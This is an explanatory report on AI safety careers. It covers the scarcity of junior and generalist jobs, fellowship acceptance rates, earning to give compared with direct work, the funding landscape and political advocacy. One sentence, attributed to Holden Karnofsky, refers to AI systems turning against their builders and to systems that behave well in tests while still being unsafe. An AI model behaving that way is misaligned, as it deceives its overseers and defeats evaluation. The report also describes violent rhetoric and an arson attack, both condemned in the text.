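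Automation is making this worse for beginners. Interviewees told MATS that experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while juniors tend to accept it and build software that others have to rewrite. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. They expected more demand for what MATS calls Amplifiers, people who coordinate projects and help turn research into action. These are impressions, mainly from technical organisations, and are better evidence about junior researchers than about operations staff. MATS had not formally checked how accurate its similar 2024 report had proved.

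A reader of the 2025 post observed that bad operations work can damage the organisation, while weak research usually wastes only a mentor's time. A missed payroll, for example, affects everyone on the staff. Employers are therefore reluctant to let beginners learn operations on the job, and beginners have few other places to learn it.

The fellowships that might provide experience are selective too. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports 126 offers from 2,203 applications for the summer programme, or 5.7%. Policy was not easier to get into, with a rate of 3.8% for applicants to the policy and strategy track and 6.4% for those to the empirical research track. SPAR, a part-time programme run by Kairos, has been easier to get into. SPAR's *Advice for applying* reports that in autumn 2025 it accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects and 33% of those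 who applied to six to ten. The second group may also have been keener or better prepared, so the extra applications probably explain only part of the difference.

In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026), a freelance web designer, describes looking for work in the field. She became worried about AI in late 2025 after watching a video about it. She redesigned one AI safety organisation's events page and another's whole website, both unpaid, while supporting herself with commercial work. She also took courses, attended a conference and had two careers advice calls, and people kept telling her that the field needed her skills. After six months she had some promising leads but no paid contract.

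Advisers had repeatedly told Marais to write in public, which she thought was a poor use of time for many people who aren't writers. Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, agreed that it is usually better to show success at the job itself, but said this is hard in fields such as recruiting. Another commenter disputed that there was a shortage of generalists, since people would not have to work unpaid for months if demand were so high, and suggested saying that the field lacks "highly skilled generalists". West liked the distinction but could not find a good way to put it in an advertisement. The word "senior" might deter talented young people, and asking for skill might attract people who are confident rather than skilled. Referrals avoid both problems, but they keep him from hiring outside his own circle.

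Long experience elsewhere does not solve the problem. In the 2026 interviews, 13 professionals with an average of 15 years' experience called AI safety the most complicated career move they had made. One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Seven job-seekers eventually could no longer justify the effort. Most of the interviewees had responded to an earlier article about the problem, so people who got in easily are probably under-represented. Even so, a process like this favours people with savings over people with dependants, which has little to do with who would do the job best.

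### New ways in

Several organisations have since created programmes for generalists. Kairos and Constellation ran the first Generator Residency in Berkeley from June to August 2026, with mentors, project budgets and a stipend of $6,000 a month plus housing and travel. The 27 residents worked on projects such as a workshop for experienced professionals considering AI safety, management training for researchers who had become managers, and a shared directory of candidates. Some worked as chiefs of staff. The organisers hope to place most residents who want jobs into full-time roles within 12 months, so the result will not be clear until summer 2027.

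MATS (2026) added a track for founders and fieldbuilders to its autumn fellowship. Gen Stream, a small London pilot for early-career generalists, looks for competence and judgement more than credentials. It warns that it may not run a cohort if it doesn't find enough suitable people.

Kairos itself has grown from three staff in January 2026 to 12, and plans to have 18 by the end of the year. It raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving to cover two years. Across all its programmes, it found about 80 past participants in full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations. Kairos calls that count conservative and believes it deserves much of the credit, but some of the 80 would have found such jobs anyway.

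The number of applicants has grown faster. Kairos received 6,000 applications for the latest round of SPAR, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people. If each application came from a different person, the acceptance rate would be somewhat above 8%, so the 2025 rates are probably out of date. Many of the new applications were weaker, but the number of strong ones rose too. Kairos also reports that many more people are moving from research into generalist work. The shortage it described in April may therefore be easing for junior jobs, while senior people remain hard to find.

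### Who can get these jobs

Hard ops is the most realistic option for the median member of the public, but only for someone with a relevant profession. A bookkeeper can do the job well without being exceptional or having read about AI alignment. But the field has only a few hundred non-research staff, so it can employ few bookkeepers. Jobs in soft ops or policy would usually require long preparation.

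The typical forum reader is closer to soft ops. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* (2026), written by a Generator resident, observes that mid-career people tend to lack knowledge of the field while young people lack professional experience. A regular reader has at least begun to learn about the field, but needs evidence that they can get things done. One organiser who commented on *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* found many of their best staff by watching which volunteers finished their tasks. *Concrete generalist projects in AI safety and how to do them* (2026) encourages people to start useful projects without waiting for a job or permission. Running a small event well is better evidence for an operations employer than writing another essay about AI risk, and it doesn't require research talent.

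Strong applicants whom research programmes have turned down have the best chance of getting these jobs, particularly in research management, where their technical knowledge is useful. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) distinguishes people who narrowly missed a place from those who need more training, those who are unlikely to succeed and those who applied for the wrong kind of work. Many organisations send all of them the same letter, so those who came close may not realise it. Almost all the letters in the paper's collection, which came from about 20 organisations, advised reapplying. That is good advice for someone who narrowly missed a place, but a capable organiser who keeps applying for research fellowships would do better to try a programme for generalists. Competition would still be stiff, as a job usually gets 300 to 500 applicants, according to a commenter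 on the pipeline overview.

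## Helping without a job in AI safety

Most people who apply for a job in AI safety will not get one, and many others who worry about AI never wanted to change careers. They can still give money, take part in politics, or use what influence they have at work and among friends. Giving money is the easiest of these to compare with a job.

### Earning to give

Earning to give means taking a well-paid job to donate a large part of the income. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* puts the usual share at 20% to 50% of salary and adds that the job itself should do no harm. Its main example is Jeff Kaufman, who could give away $125,000 of his $250,000 salary at Google, nearly enough to pay two non-profit chief executives $65,000 each. He left Google in 2022 to work on detecting new pandemics by monitoring wastewater, and now expects to do more good through his work than through his donations.

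In *The contribution of average direct worker in AI risks*, a question on the EA Forum, a 19-year-old student compared working on AI risk with donating to it. The student could study computer science for four years, or computer science and dentistry for eight. If impact is heavy-tailed, the student reasoned, an average worker on AI risk may contribute almost nothing compared with the talented few. A dentist could donate an extra $80,000 a year, which might support an independent researcher whom the usual funders had turned down. If that researcher was more talented than the student, the donation would do more good than the student's own work on AI risk.

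The weak point of this argument is that researchers' impact is heavy-tailed too. A researcher whom several funders have rejected is not obviously one of the talented few, and a dentist has less time and knowledge than a professional grantmaker to judge whether the funders were wrong.

One reader suggested asking organisations how much more they value a recent hire than the second-best candidate. The reader also said that non-profits working on AI risk usually spend more than $80,000 a year per employee, so someone who fits the job well is presumably worth more to them than the donation. But this comparison leaves out what the second-best candidate would have done.

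Suppose, with invented figures, that a job is worth $450,000 a year to an organisation and the next-best candidate would do it 90% as well. Taking the job then adds only $45,000 a year, less than the $80,000 the dentist donates. If the next-best candidate would do it 70% as well, taking the job adds $135,000, more than the donation. The two options are equal at about 82%. In general, if a job is worth V and the next-best candidate would achieve a fraction r of that, taking it adds V(1 − r). The donation may also be partly replaceable. If other donors would have given half the money anyway, the dentist adds only $40,000, which is less than taking the job adds even when the next-best candidate would do it 90% as well.

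Another reader pointed out that a dentist starts earning four years later than a computer science graduate. In the 90% case, a graduate who went straight into AI safety would stay ahead until about 13 years after both began their degrees, when the graduate would have contributed nine years at $45,000 and the dentist five at $80,000. For someone starting now, dentistry therefore contributes more only if donations still matter around 2040. Few graduates do go straight into AI safety, so their head start is usually smaller. But a software engineer can also earn to give, and starts sooner than a dentist.

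The boldest reply valued an extra early-career safety researcher at roughly $5 million a year in donations, far more than the dentist's $80,000. Its writer thought the inputs conservative but warned that the result was very sensitive to unknown parameters. A bigger problem is that the estimate is in dollars given to the kind of charity GiveWell recommends, mostly in global health, whereas the dentist would fund AI safety. If $80,000 does pay for a researcher for a year, and a researcher is worth $5 million on this scale, then the donation is worth $5 million too. The comparison still depends on whether the student or the funded researcher would do better work.

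80,000 Hours now considers earning to give worth thinking about for many people but not typically the best way to have an impact, though many still think of it as the organization's top recommendation. It suits people who would excel in a well-paid career, already have one they like, or cannot find a suitable job working on the problem directly. It also suits problems that need money more than people, and it is doubtful whether AI safety is one of them.

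The best-known person to earn to give was Sam Bankman-Fried, whom 80,000 Hours used to feature as an example. His cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022 with billions of dollars of customers' money missing, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. 80,000 Hours considers corruption a serious danger for people trying to become extremely rich, but not for an accountant or engineer who gives away part of a salary. They are more likely to drift away from their plans and stop donating, and 80,000 Hours recommends a public pledge and like-minded friends to guard against this. If someone takes a job speeding up AI development in order to fund AI safety, the work could easily do more harm than their donations could undo.

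### What a donation adds now

In 2017 donors gave around $9 million to AI safety. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026), Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million in 2025 and plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, began as a way to give away the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna (Transformer, *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*). It probably provides well over half of the field's philanthropic money, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*.

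Someone who gives $1,000 therefore adds about a millionth of what one funder plans to spend this year. A small donation can still do a lot of good if it is spent well, but the large funders are already struggling to spend what they have. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate of 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide. If together they direct $1 billion a year, each is responsible for $17 million to $33 million. Luke Muehlhauser, now a managing director at Coefficient Giving, expects a new AI grantmaker there to direct more than $30 million in the first year. Without that person, he says, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. His remarks appeared in an 80,000 Hours profile encouraging people to become grantmakers, and Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours. However, other large funders also told 80,000 Hours that they were short of staff.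 The shortage doesn't help most readers much, since even entry-level grantmaking jobs are hard to get.

A small donation probably adds little to projects that large funders already like, but it can add more to those they cannot or will not fund. By early 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation had stopped supporting many Republican-leaning think tanks, work on the possible sentience of AI systems, and organisations close to the rationalist community, including LessWrong. American charities may do only limited lobbying and may not support candidates. Another kind of non-profit can lobby freely, but its donors get no tax deduction, and private foundations find such groups awkward to fund. Large funders also easily miss new projects that need less than $250,000. Small donors can't fill every gap, though. ControlAI, which lobbies politicians about the risk of extinction, has been accepting only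 gifts of $100,000 or more.

80,000 Hours warns grantmakers that a project may lack funding because other funders examined it and found something wrong. A part-time donor is even less likely than a grantmaker to know when this has happened. Small donors have the best chance of choosing better than professional grantmakers when they know the people involved, for example when they have watched a local organiser run events for two years on no budget.

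Much more money may be coming. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that the seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund and matches employees' gifts of shares with shares of its own.

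No one knows how much of this money will reach AI safety. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, and the founders' pledges are not legally binding. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told AsiaOne that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Donors may also prefer global health or animal welfare. But even 1% of the founders' pledges would be $1.1 billion, about as much as Coefficient Giving plans to spend this year.

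If the money does arrive, small donations will do more good before it than after. One donor on the EA Forum calculated that a gift of $100,000 would add 9% to the relevant funding one year but only 1% the next. Advocacy may be an exception, because some people in the field expect Anthropic's staff to favour technical research over campaigns against AI companies. Planning a career around the windfall would be rash. When FTX's founders began funding AI safety, people left well-paid jobs to start new organisations. A few months later the money vanished, and they had to compete for the remaining funding.

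### Political action

In 2025 the AI industry spent over $100 million lobbying the US federal government, while the largest lobbying non-profit in AI safety spent $310,000. Anthropic has since given $20 million to an advocacy group that favours regulation, but Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by AI executives and investors, has reported raising more than $75 million. The writer who compiled the lobbying figures reasonably took the industry's spending as evidence that lobbying works, but it does not show that a much smaller budget on the other side would work too.

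Citizens can also use their votes and time without being hired by anyone. On its *Take action* page, PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, suggests emailing politicians, lobbying governments, handing out flyers, signing petitions and joining or organising protests. It also advises most beginners in alignment research to switch to advocacy, because it expects their research to come too late. The page calls emails to politicians "completely overpowered" but gives no evidence for this.

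Nobody seems to have measured whether emails, phone calls, canvassing or protests about AI change what legislators do. Campaigners mostly count activity. ControlAI, for example, has briefed more than 250 lawmakers in four countries, but that doesn't show whether any of them changed their vote. Perhaps the most impressive result is the defeat of a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation in the US, which 80,000 Hours credits to a campaign that relied on philanthropic money. It is unknown how much ordinary citizens contributed. A clearer case comes from outside AI. In Zurich, a local effective altruism group launched a ballot initiative that led the city to more than double its foreign aid budget, but few places let citizens put AI policy to a vote like that.

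A grantmaker quoted in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* said that feedback from policy work is so weak and slow that even experienced advocates often disagree strongly about which of their own actions helped. An email is worth sending even if it rarely matters, because it takes only ten minutes, but giving up a year to organise a campaign needs a stronger justification.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) concludes that the field should join forces with people who have other concerns about AI. For years, it argues, the field relied on experts talking privately to executives and officials, which left the public debate to industry lobbyists and angry populists. Politicians respond to voters, and voters dislike AI. In an NBC News poll, they viewed it less favourably, on balance, than ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. But most of them worry about jobs, surveillance,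 children and data centres, and a 2025 poll found that extinction ranked last among the public's concerns in every demographic group. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026, which demanded a pause in the AI race, drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes a popular movement. He fears that a movement that tries to address everyone's concerns will end up dropping extinction risk, which ought to be central. Demands that attract many people, such as a ban on new data centres, may also make poor policy. In his view, the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and a badly run movement could ruin both.

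Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, calls this attitude "anti-politics". He argues that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that the organised groups that turn up will shape the result. If the AI safety community stays away, its concerns will be left out. He also thinks the community can never match the industry's money and influence without allies.

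McCoy is probably right that AI will become a political issue even if safety advocates stay out of politics. But this does not answer Leicht's main worry, since a movement can win on data centres and still get no action on extinction risk. Transformer acknowledges that no hard numbers show that a broader movement would make regulation easier to pass. The 2025 poll supports both sides, because a cause at the bottom of the public's list needs allies but is also likely to be the first thing they trade away. A volunteer can make this trade less likely by asking for something specific that addresses catastrophic risk, such as mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models, even when talking to people who came because of a data centre.

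Campaigning suits people without technical training. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that explains AI risk to the public, worked in television and video production for decades and knew nothing about AI until a few years ago. He wants large numbers of "regular people" to talk about AI risk in their own communities. One writer imagined two million loosely committed activists each giving two hours a month. That would total 48 million hours a year, equivalent to about 27,000 full-time jobs, or several times the size of the AI safety field. Organising them would take a lot of work, and the writer did not explain who would do it.

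Sherman's career also shows how advocacy can backfire. The Center for AI Safety hired him to run public engagement, then parted ways with him about two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the language. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer argues that organised politics gives angry people a better outlet than violence, and points out that decades of climate activism have not led to the violence against oil executives that one might expect. Less dramatically, grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regretted funding advocacy that provoked a political backlash.

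### Spare time and ordinary careers

Holden Karnofsky, when he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, argued that practically everyone can help by spreading ideas about AI risk, even if only by talking to friends. He thought listeners should come away able to defend a reasonable position in a detailed discussion, which takes more than agreeing that AI is dangerous. He particularly wanted people to understand how an AI system could turn against the people who built it, and why a system that behaves well in tests might still be unsafe.

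Karnofsky worried that people would take in only half of the message. Someone might try to convince a friend that AI will be extremely powerful and that building it too fast is dangerous. The first point is easier to grasp, so the friend may accept it, miss the second, and go off to help the right company or country build powerful AI first. Karnofsky said he had seen something like this happen several times. In one famous case, according to Transformer, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a warning about the dangers, partly motivated the founding of OpenAI.

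PauseAI gives nearly the opposite advice, telling supporters to be bold and leave out caveats unless someone asks. A short, blunt message is probably fine in an email asking a politician for a particular law. Karnofsky's approach is safer in a conversation with a friend who might go and work in AI, and a friend will usually listen for longer than a politician's office.

People with high earnings may help more by donating than by volunteering. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and volunteers to do minimum-wage work for a charity. By working one more hour and donating the pay, the lawyer could fund 100 people to do that work instead. But most salaried people cannot earn more by working an extra hour, and a small AI safety group may need an evening of a lawyer's advice more than money.

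For many people, the largest resource is the job they already have. One EA Forum writer illustrated this with two invented software engineers. James spends two years and 600 applications getting a job in an EA organisation, where he improves its website. John gives up after one rejection, joins a food-processing company, donates part of his salary and gradually improves how the company treats animals and the environment. If James hadn't taken his job, someone much like him probably would have, whereas nobody else at John's company would have made those changes. The writer advised people who apply to EA jobs at random to stop.

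The writer chose the examples to favour John, since James could have found a job more important than running a website, and John's employer could have ignored him. One reader replied that if a few deeply committed people have most of the impact, persuading many others to do a little may achieve less than the writer hoped. Another noted that someone who is mediocre now may improve, and that experience in an ordinary job can lead to a better one later.

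The argument works best in AI safety for people whose ordinary work already relates to AI. Karnofsky recommended starting in information security outside AI, because protecting powerful models from theft will need experienced people. He also recommended working on other technology issues in government, because officials who do so may later handle AI. A civil servant who drafts a sensible rule on buying AI systems can help without ever calling the work AI safety. Someone at the food-processing company has much less opportunity to help through their job. PauseAI suggests asking managers to take a public position on AI risk, but few AI companies or governments will care what a food manufacturer thinks, and an employee who presses the matter could lose goodwill they might need for something more useful.
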